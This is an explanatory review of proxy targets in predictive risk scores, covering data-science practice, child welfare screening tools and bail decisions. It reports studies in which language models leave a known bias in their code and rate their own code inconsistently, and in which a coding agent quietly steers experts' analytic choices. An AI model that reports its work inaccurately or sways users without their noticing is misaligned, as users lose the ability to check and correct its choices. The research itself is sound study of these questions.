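One participant gave up a project because none of these strategies could save it. The model was supposed to identify patients at risk of coeliac disease in a general clinic, and it predicted test results accurately. But doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, so the results provided little information about the clinic's other patients. This problem is called selective labels, and measuring accuracy on the tested patients would not have revealed it. The participant noticed it because of a personal interest in biostatistics, and only later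 learned of methods from that field that would have suited the data.

### How data scientists check their choice

Participants seldom used the formal terms of validity testing, but several of their checks resembled its methods. One drew on knowledge of emergency departments to question length of stay as a measure of illness, since a patient might be there for 12 hours because the department was crowded or short of staff. Another, who wanted to know whether students were using hints to avoid thinking, looked at response times and hint use as well as wrong answers, because a student may try hard and still be wrong. A third matched the outcome to the size of the change under study, using end-of-year results for a large revision of the platform and single-lesson results for a small one.

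Other checks used particular cases. The essay-scoring team printed out essays and asked former teachers to explain why each had received its score. Another team predicted which parts of a medical record a clinician would need, and tested whether highlighting those parts saved clinicians time.

Participants also made quick checks, such as comparing the share of patients with a diagnosis code against the known prevalence of the disease. A large mismatch is a good reason to reject a proxy, but a match is only weak evidence for it. In the earlier hypothetical group of 100 patients, the cost proxy would pass this check despite misclassifying 13 people. Guerdan and colleagues report that participants knew these checks were necessary but not sufficient.

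### The case for improvised measurement

Guerdan and colleagues argue that researchers should support this way of working instead of replacing it with top-down planning. Most data scientists can't collect new data to suit their question. Working directly with the data can also expose problems that planning would miss, as when the essay model never gave a six. Guerdan and colleagues therefore oppose a strict form of preregistration, in which a team has to fix its outcome before training a model, and compare it to blindfolding the bricoleur.

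Data scientists are similarly cautious about latent variable models, which estimate an unobserved quantity from several proxies. One participant had used such a model to measure student engagement, but software engineers and product managers distrusted it when it showed that their new features had not worked. The participant went back to a single outcome they considered "hard data". Such distrust is an obstacle to using these models, though in this case colleagues rejected the measure because they disliked the result.

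The strongest evidence against improvisation, from the same interviews, is that participants in several projects lowered their standards for validity to make a model simpler or more accurate. Guerdan and colleagues call this "standard erosion". They recommend that teams set a minimum standard for each criterion before they start, and abandon the project if no available outcome meets them all. This is a reasonable compromise between top-down planning and leaving the team free to change the outcome, but nobody has tested it. A minimum for validity will also be harder to enforce than a minimum AUC, because people can argue about whether an outcome meets it.

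Participants also excused weak measures by saying that little was at stake. That may be fair when choosing between two versions of a maths lesson, but it doesn't justify similar improvisation in bail or child welfare, where a mistaken score can affect someone's liberty or family.

The study's interviews are evidence that these practices can occur, but they don't show how common the practices are. Guerdan and colleagues recruited the 15 participants through their own professional networks, and the most detailed examples come from experienced people describing their own work. One of the 15 had abandoned a project over a flaw in its target. Even if the sample had been random, the share of all data scientists who had done so could be anywhere from less than 1 to about 32 per cent.

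### Asking a language model for a risk score

Analysts can now ask a language model to carry out a whole analysis, including choosing the training data. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston tested whether 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic would choose the right quantity to predict when past decisions had affected the recorded outcomes. They tested six models in August 2026 and five newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in September.

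The models had to predict three outcomes: whether someone would refer a child to a welfare hotline again, patients' healthcare costs, and the earnings of people who might need job training. In each case the organisation wanted to know what would happen without its help, but some people in the data had received help. Code counted as correct if it accounted for this by training only on people who had not received help, including the decision as a feature and setting it to "no help" when making predictions, or re-weighting the untreated cases to represent everyone.

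Every prompt contained a short description of the task, an explanation of each column and ten sample rows. Zhang and Coston added one of six kinds of guidance or none. They sent each prompt 30 times for each data set, including two versions of the child welfare data, and collected 9,240 responses. They used another language model to classify the code instead of running it. Its classifications of the newest models' code matched a human author's in 104 of 105 cases in the main check.

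The table shows the percentage of responses with correct code, using the main version of the child welfare data.

| Guidance added to the prompt | Child welfare, older models | Child welfare, newest | Health care, older models | Health care, newest | Employment, older models | Employment, newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 23 | 0 | 2 | 20 | 78 |
| Plain description of the setting | 51 | 100 | 57 | 99 | 51 | 99 |
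| Description with a brief statement of the target | 56 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 79 | 100 |
| Description with a full definition of the target | 68 | 100 | 72 | 99 | 78 | 100 |
| Target and assumption in mathematical notation | 93 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Instruction to train on untreated cases | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Notation and instruction together | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

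Results differed widely between models. Without guidance on the child welfare task, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote correct code in 24 of 30 responses, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. The older models averaged 51 per cent with a plain description, but three of them were almost always right and three almost never were.

Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did best on employment because the data come from a famous job-training trial, which researchers have long used to study cause and effect. The models may have learned the right approach from that research. If so, the 78 per cent success rate is a poor indication of how well they would handle an organisation's own data.

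The jump to 99 per cent or more also needs careful reading, because the "plain description" contained much of the answer. The child welfare version stated that outcomes might depend on the screening decision, since screening could protect children. It also stated that the code could use this decision during training, but that the finished model should not require it as an input. The result shows that the newest models can act on a problem once someone has described it, but the first row of the table is the better measure of whether they will do so unprompted.

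### Problems that stay in the code

Many responses from the newest models mentioned the problem without fixing it. The table divides their 150 responses to each task without guidance.

| Task | Correct code | Problem mentioned but not fixed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 34 | 86 | 30 |
| Health care | 3 | 60 | 87 |
| Employment | 117 | 21 | 12 |

These responses arguably followed the prompt, which was for a model of recorded re-referrals, and a model that predicts them with a clear warning is an honest answer. Of the 86 child welfare responses in the middle column, 63 warned that the code did not estimate the risk without intervention, but only 25 of 60 did in health care. A warning also helps only if the analyst reads it and knows what to change, and someone who just runs the code will get a risk score that looks finished.

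The size of the resulting error depends on how many people received help. In the child welfare data, the agency investigated about half of the calls. The average risk was 0.3 without an investigation and 0.1 with one, so a model trained on every call would predict an average risk of about 0.2, but the agency needs to know the risk without an investigation, which is 0.3.

The health care programme had enrolled only 0.9 per cent of patients. If enrolment raised a patient's yearly costs by $5,000, including the enrolled patients would raise average costs by only about $45, though the distortion would be larger for the kinds of patients the programme often enrolled. The original audit found a far larger gap in costs between similarly ill Black and White patients. Zhang and Coston point out that even correct code would not fix that problem, because the task used cost as a proxy for need.

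Zhang and Coston's study offers only weak evidence on whether language models notice a bad proxy. In a separate check of 120 healthcare responses from four of the older models, 10 responses linked healthcare costs to unequal access to care. The check was designed to find out whether the models recognised the published data, so some of those 10 responses may have repeated a well-known finding from memory. How well language models choose between proxies is still an open question.

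Correct code also relies on assumptions, such as ignorability, that were seldom stated in the responses. When the prompt included an instruction to train on untreated cases, statements of any such assumption appeared in only 2 per cent of the older models' correct responses and 21 per cent of the newest models'.

Asking a model whether its code is sound is also an unreliable check. Zhang and Coston asked the six older models to rate their confidence that the training data they chose avoided the distortion. In 331 of 1,260 cases, a model answered that the question did not apply when asked for a percentage, but chose a confidence level for the same code when given a list of categories. Zhang and Coston advise analysts to specify the target, the assumptions and the training records in the prompt, then read the code to check which columns and records it uses. They have not tested this advice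 in an organisation.

### When analysts follow the agent

A reviewer can catch these mistakes only by questioning the model's choices. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) observes that experts who hand work to an AI agent usually expect to keep the important decisions. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested this expectation in a randomised trial, and Zhang and Coston cite that trial as a reason for their own study.

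Fifty specialists in causal inference used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They made four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options, and then recommended whether to expand or end the programme. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the participants did not know that its preferences were assigned.

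One of the decisions described in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) was whether to measure the outcome as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost. This choice can reverse a conclusion. If a programme raises yields by 10 per cent and operating costs by 20 per cent, it succeeds on yield per hectare, but yield per unit of cost falls by about 8 per cent.

Participants chose the agent's preferred option in 86 per cent of the analytical decisions, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. They did so in 92 per cent of decisions about the outcome measure, according to Zhang and Coston. The agent's preference also made participants who had already taken a side 53 percentage points more likely to switch.

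The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain, at 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations using only the coin flips for the analytical decisions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time. Much of the agent's influence may therefore have come through earlier choices about what to measure and how.

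The participants' accounts gave little sign of this. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

The trial doesn't show that experts would accept a bad proxy, because both options were always defensible. Little was at stake for participants who followed a reasonable suggestion, since the cooperative was fictional and the work took about an hour. The German news article *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (KIberblick, 2026) also reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Still, an effect of 72 percentage points on the analytical decisions is too large to attribute to chance, and choosing a proxy is a decision in which several options can look reasonable.

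A smaller study suggests that expertise offers some protection. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used an agent to complete a data science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but more often produced invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, though they finished less of the test. Participants chose how much to delegate, so the invalid solutions may be partly due to differences between those who delegated more and those who delegated less, rather than to the delegation itself.

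### Whether to predict at all

Choosing a better outcome does not help if the organisation should not be scoring people at all. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and Barocas criticise systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them accordingly. They argue that such systems fail by the standards used to justify them and that redesigning them does not easily fix the problems. Zhang and Coston summarise the paper as identifying recurring harms and limitations and placing the burden of justification on developers.

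The evidence on proxies supports this argument. Developers usually defend a model by its accuracy on the proxy, and fixing one defect can leave a larger one in place, as the health care task shows. The people being scored generally can't investigate these problems because they have neither the data nor the model. It therefore seems fair to ask developers for evidence that the score identifies the people it is meant to, rather than wait for patients or defendants to prove that it doesn't.

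Defenders of prediction can reply that decisions made without a model also rest on flawed proxies. A doctor who judges need from the patients who come to appointments will overlook those who stay away. Emergency physicians in Florida missed more strokes in Black patients, whom they tested less often. Removing a model would leave people's own proxies in place, and these are harder to examine. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare three labels on the same patients because a model's label is explicit, but nobody can re-run a doctor's judgement on thousands of patients with a different definition of need.

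This reply shows that a model should be compared with the decisions it would replace, but not that the model would do better. In the Allegheny child welfare data, the model that ignored the effects of investigations was no better than chance at finding the cases that led to placement. A model can also repeat the same mistake wherever an organisation uses it, while individual doctors or judges make different mistakes that may partly cancel out, unless they share a prejudice.

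Instead of relying on a model or an expert's judgement, organisations could also help everyone who qualifies, use a simple published rule or hold a lottery. Suppose a hospital has 20 places for the hypothetical 100 patients, of whom 20 have high need. A lottery would give places to 4 high-need patients on average, while choosing at random among the 23 patients with high costs would reach about 13. A flawed proxy can therefore direct scarce help much better than chance. However, this example assumes that the hospital can predict costs perfectly, and the high-need patients the proxy misses may come mostly from one group.

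The case against predicting is stronger when a high score leads to punishment or surveillance. A hospital with 20 places has to choose who gets them, but a court has no quota of defendants to detain, so it can decline to act on a prediction without needing another way to choose. The case is stronger still if the court can't show how well re-arrest measures reoffending.

Some language models in Zhang and Coston's study raised a similar concern. In 44 responses on child welfare, 43 of them from GPT-5.6 Sol, the model declined to build a score for individual children, citing concerns about ranking families. GPT-5.6 Sol instead supplied code for group statistics, such as re-referral rates by screening decision. None of the five newest models declined. Zhang and Coston recommend taking such objections seriously but not relying on a model to raise them. They treat choosing a correct target as only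 an early step in deciding whether to use a score at all.

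## How people decide when the model predicts a proxy

Organisations that use a risk score usually leave the final decision to a person. That person cares about the target outcome but sees a prediction of the proxy, so their judgment and the score can differ even when both are correct. For example, a social worker may correctly judge that a child is safe tonight, while the score correctly predicts that the county will place the child in foster care next year.

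The best-documented case is the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where staff have worked with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016. In May 2024, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) said the tool aided more than 80 screening decisions a day and that several other places used similar tools, including Los Angeles County and three counties in Colorado.

### The score and the call

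For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors at the Allegheny hotline. A call screener takes the report, looks up the family's records and runs the tool, which gives a score from 1 to 20. The screener then recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. If the score is 18 or higher, a supervisor who doesn't want an investigation has to override the tool and explain why in writing. The investigators never see the score.

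The tool and the staff consider different things:

| | Tool | Call screeners and supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Placement outside the home | Danger to the child |
| Period | The next two years | Now and the near future |
| Current report | A broad category, such as neglect | The details, who is calling, and why |
| Past records | Many features with fixed weights | Evidence to interpret, which may be out of date |

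The designers gave the model a longer time horizon so that staff would consider long-term risk as well as the immediate allegation. In 2018, a deputy director at the county attributed the staff's focus on the allegation partly to a lack of trust in the score. But some workers told Kawakami and colleagues that long-term risk was the wrong basis for a screening decision, however accurate the prediction. Others accepted the use of long-term risk but didn't know how to combine a two-year forecast with the report they were screening.

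The county and its staff therefore partly disagree about the target outcome. Placement could be a reasonable proxy for harm over two years but a poor one for immediate danger. A supervisor who overrides a high score may accept the prediction but think the model predicts the wrong outcome.

### Why workers override scores

Many overrides relied on information the model didn't have. In one case, the tool had counted the records of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, so staff disregarded the high score. In another, the score was low, but staff chose to investigate because of what the caller said about a visiting relative. Some families had high scores because parents in a custody dispute kept reporting each other. A screener who has spoken to the people involved can judge why they made those reports.

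Workers also objected to what the tool predicts. One supervisor said that truant teenagers could get high scores because of their families' history with public services, although missing school doesn't put a 15-year-old in serious danger. A call screener pointed out that only the agency can remove a child, so the agency's own involvement raises the risk of removal (the arrow from D to Y in the causal diagram).

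The workers' beliefs about the tool were sometimes wrong. The county told them little about how it worked because it worried they might manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. They learned by guessing scores together and by re-running the tool with a family member left out. They worked out that past referrals raise the score. But some thought the current allegation had no effect, although the tool has used the allegation's broad category since 2018. Many also thought that adding people to a report always raised the score, although additional children lower it. A worker can therefore override a score for a mistaken reason and still be right about the child.

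Agreement with the score is also hard to interpret. Staff believed that an analytics team was watching how often they overrode high scores, and some said they had agreed with the tool against their own judgement. One screener claimed never to have changed a recommendation because of the score, but a researcher saw them do so. All four supervisors and four of the screeners said the score helped when they were unsure or, in one case, in a hurry.

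The study covers 13 people in one office, but research elsewhere found similar behaviour. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on history and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision to match it. They did not object to algorithms in principle.

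Experience may also matter. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers at a child abuse hotline made decisions closer to the scores than senior workers who had done the job before the tool arrived. This could mean that new staff rely on the tool too much or that senior staff are reluctant to change how they work, and measuring agreement doesn't show which. If new staff do rely on it too much, an agency with high turnover could gradually lose the people best able to notice what the score misses.

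### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared the Allegheny workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. In April 2022 the county sent them better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table gives the corrected share of children investigated, for referrals where the workers had a choice.

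| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The last row assumes an investigation for every child the tool classed as high-risk, which is 58 per cent of children. The workers investigated only about 47 per cent of Black and White children, so the two rows reflect different numbers of investigations. But the tool's gap was also wider than the workers' at the much stricter cut-off for a mandatory investigation. At that cut-off, the tool flagged 32.5 per cent of Black children and 20.8 per cent of White children, a gap of 11.7 points. The difference in the number of investigations therefore probably doesn't explain why the workers' gap was smaller.

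The researchers showed the workers the original results and asked them for an explanation. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post by one of the researchers, reports that workers thought the tool scored families with long public records too high, and that Black families often had more such records. A few said they consciously tried to reduce racial disparities, but most saw the smaller gap as a side effect of looking at each family's situation, for example by disregarding a prison sentence from ten years ago.

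A smaller gap is not necessarily more accurate. Some gap would be justified if the Black children in these referrals were in greater danger on average, but if they were not, even 7 points would be too much. Measures of accuracy don't settle this. In the original data, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the workers at predicting the outcomes it was built to predict. In the corrected data, it was 2 points less accurate (48.4 per cent compared with 50.4). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about whether the tool or the workers are more accurate, and they object to judging workers by outcomes the workers aren't trying to predict.

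The county had credited the tool with reducing the racial gap, based on a 2019 study in which the gap fell from 9 to 7 points. In the corrected data, it fell by less than 1 point. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2022) studied the same question, and a later version also found a decrease. It is not obvious how a tool with a wider gap than the workers' could narrow theirs. One possible answer comes from a randomised trial in Colorado.

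### A randomised trial in child protection

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers decided whether to investigate reports involving 4,681 children. For randomly selected households, the team could see a score from 1 to 20. As in Allegheny, the score predicted placement within two years, but this tool did not use the current allegation. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73 per cent of cases where it was available.

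Grimon and Mills evaluated the tool with hospital records rather than with the proxy it predicts. They linked the children in the trial to records from the whole state, which the developers had not used. They then combined six types of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into a harm index, measured in standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome after the first report | Without the score | Effect of making the score available | p-value |
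|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 | −0.05 SD | 0.046 |
| High-priority admissions per child | 0.54 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.17 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Visits with a maltreatment diagnosis per child | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Share of children in the worst 1% for harm | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

All six types of visit became less common, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The evidence is still not conclusive, because Grimon and Mills chose the six types in advance but not the combined index or the analysis of the worst 1 per cent, and the p-value for the index is only just below 0.05.

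The teams achieved this without following the score. They investigated about as many children as before, and no more of those with high scores. But the children they chose not to investigate later suffered 0.06 standard deviations less harm than uninvestigated children did without the tool, so the teams seem to have become better at recognising who was safe. Their notes also mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that a quick summary of the family's history let workers concentrate on whether the new report described something different.

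The workers may also have been judging who would benefit from an investigation rather than who was at greatest risk. The agency had already investigated 30 per cent of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, and another visit might have added little. To check whether teams should have followed the score, Grimon and Mills estimated the results of investigating the highest-scoring 30 per cent of children instead. Under assumptions that favoured this rule, and with realistic values for the benefit of an investigation, the teams with the score did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

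An evaluation using only the agency's own records would have missed the improvement, because the trial found no significant change in placements or new reports to the hotline. New reports from the police fell by 12.5 per cent and those from school staff rose by 7.6 per cent, though either change could be due to chance. Hospital visits are also a proxy for harm, but they don't depend on whether someone calls the hotline.

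The results on race suggest an answer to the Allegheny puzzle. Without the score, teams investigated Black children with below-average risk scores 60 percentage points more often than other children with similar scores. With the score, they investigated both groups at about the same rate. A tool may therefore narrow the racial gap in workers' decisions by showing them which families have little history, even if it scores Black families higher on average. This is tentative, because the trial included only 170 Black children. Gaps in harm by race, sex, ethnicity and income also appeared to shrink, but not significantly. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills traced to a software error.

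The Colorado teams also knew more about their tool than the Allegheny screeners did. Their training included examples in which the right decision went against the score, and at the end of the trial supervisors correctly recalled that the score summarised history, not every kind of future risk. This knowledge may have helped the teams use the tool well, but the trial did not compare different kinds of training. The Colorado county is also richer than average and 92 per cent White.

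Broader evidence is less encouraging. Eiermann (2024) studied more than a million maltreatment investigations in 121 American counties, some of which had adopted predictive tools. It found that the tools reduced the share of investigated children with confirmed maltreatment by about 1 per cent, mostly among lower-risk, Black and Hispanic children. Confirmations rose among high-risk and poorer children, and the tools did not reduce later confirmations. However, the agencies decide what to confirm, so this measure has the same weakness as reports to the hotline.

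People may not use a prediction even when it targets a better quantity. Liu and colleagues describe a large trial in which employment caseworkers could see which programme would help each jobseeker most, according to estimated treatment effects. The caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations. By contrast, a data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. That programme included advice for students as well as predictions, so the predictions alone may not explain the increase.

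### Goals that the score leaves out

Even a perfect prediction of the target outcome would leave out a decision-maker's other goals, which are called omitted payoffs. In child welfare, these include keeping families together and staying within the law. One Allegheny supervisor screened out a case with a score of 13 partly to avoid overloading caseworkers.

A score can change how people balance these goals. In a 2021 online experiment on bail, which Guerdan and colleagues discuss, Ben Green and Yiling Chen found that participants who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk.

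Suppose a judge detains a defendant if

w · r > c,

where r is the risk of a new crime, w is the weight the judge gives it, and c is the cost of taking away the defendant's freedom. With w = 1 and c = 0.4, the judge detains anyone whose risk is above 40 per cent. If seeing a score raises w to 1.25, the cut-off falls to 32 per cent. A defendant whose risk the judge had already put at 35 per cent would now go to jail, even if the score was also 35 per cent and told the judge nothing new.

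An evaluation of the judge's predictions alone would find no change, because the judge's estimate of the risk stayed the same. The problem would be worse if the score predicted a proxy, such as re-arrest, that overstated the defendant's risk of committing a crime, because the judge would then be giving extra weight to an inflated number.

In the Colorado trial, teams with the score did not investigate more families, so this shift is not inevitable. But those teams had a limited number of investigators, and judges face no such limit when they detain one more defendant.

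### When an override is a mistake

Researchers often say that people over-rely on an algorithm when they follow its bad advice and under-rely on it when they reject its good advice. To tell good advice from bad, most studies use the recorded outcome, which works only if that outcome is a good proxy for the target outcome.

Suppose a worker and a tool disagree about 100 children. In each case one says the child is in danger and the other says the child is not, so exactly one is right. According to the proxy, the tool is right 60 times and the worker 40 times, and a researcher might conclude that the worker should defer to the tool more often. But suppose the proxy is wrong about 30 of the children. The table shows how the result depends on which 30.

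| Where the proxy's 30 errors fall | Tool right | Worker right |
|---|---|---|
| All in cases where the proxy supports the tool | 30 | 70 |
| Spread evenly over all cases | 54 | 46 |
| All in cases where the proxy supports the worker | 90 | 10 |

If the errors are systematic, the truth is likely to be closer to the first row than the last, because the tool learned from the proxy and reproduces its systematic errors. If placement records exaggerate the danger to children in families with long public records, the tool will exaggerate it too, and a worker who notices will count as wrong. Only errors the tool could not have learned, such as random slips in the records, should spread more evenly.

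Guerdan and colleagues distinguish experts who are right to doubt a misaligned model from experts who rely on a model less than they should. They warn that organisations that can't tell the two apart may pressure experts to follow a flawed model. Allegheny County staff described pressure not to override high scores too often. That pressure would be reasonable only if the county knew that most overrides were mistakes.

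A glitch in the first version of the Allegheny tool produced incorrect scores. Kawakami and colleagues report that an earlier analysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues found workers could reliably recognise and override erroneous recommendations. Following a miscalculated score is a mistake even if the proxy is a good one. But recognising a miscalculated score is different from recognising that a correctly calculated score predicts the wrong thing, so this finding is only indirect evidence that the workers' other overrides were sound.

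Workers who disagree with a doubtful proxy can still be wrong. They may be prejudiced or tired, or they may misunderstand the tool. An agency should first vet the proxy, for example with the Oracle Test, and then check overrides against an outcome that the proxy doesn't determine.

The Colorado hospital data allow such a check. Teams chose not to investigate some children who had the highest score. Later harm among these children was almost 0.6 SD above average when teams couldn't see the score, but only about 0.1 SD above average when they could. The difference could be chance (p = 0.07), but it suggests that the disagreements that remained once teams saw the score were mostly reasonable, and that forcing teams to investigate every such child would have achieved little. An agency that counted each of these decisions as under-reliance would have concluded the opposite.

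### What 72 experiments left out

Guerdan and colleagues examined how far laboratory research had dealt with these problems. They started from an existing review of experiments on algorithm-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021, then added studies from 2022 and recent preprints. They kept the 72 studies that involved predictions and left out language-processing tasks.

Of the 72 experiments, 66 (92 per cent) treated the proxy as the target outcome, gave the person and the model the same information, and assumed that decisions did not affect outcomes. One of these, the jellybean experiment, tested whether people counted better if they had to wait before seeing the model's answer.

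The other six experiments each examined one complication. Two gave participants information that the model lacked about houses, one dealt with disagreement about toxic comments, one with selection bias in hiring, and two, including Green and Chen's, with omitted payoffs in court decisions. No experiment varied the effect of decisions on outcomes, and none combined several sources of bias.

These gaps limit what the experiments can tell a hospital or a child welfare agency:

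- If the proxy is wrong, a training course or explanation that makes people agree with the model more often could make their decisions worse, even though the same method worked in the laboratory.
- If participants see nothing that the model doesn't, they lack the main reason Allegheny workers gave for overriding it. Kawakami and colleagues warn that this may give the model an artificial advantage.
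- If decisions can't change outcomes, an experiment can't show whether people recognise who would benefit from help as opposed to who is at high risk.

The experiments remain useful for tasks that resemble them. A study of jellybeans may apply to estimating forest cover from satellite images, but it is much less relevant to bail decisions. Guerdan and colleagues give estimating forest cover as an example of a task where the decision doesn't change the answer.

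Grimon and Mills's trial fills part of the gap because investigations could change what happened to the children, workers had information the model lacked, and hospital records provided a measure of harm other than the proxy. But the trial varied only whether teams could see the score. All the scores came from the same model, so the results don't show whether workers would notice a worse proxy or make better use of a good one.

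A direct test would randomly assign decision-makers to scores from models trained on different labels. A hospital could show some doctors predicted costs and others predicted illness, tell half of each group what their score predicts, and compare which patients they enrol. If doctors who know their score predicts costs correct for untreated illness, a flawed proxy may do limited harm. But the doctors in the care management audit did little to correct the scores.
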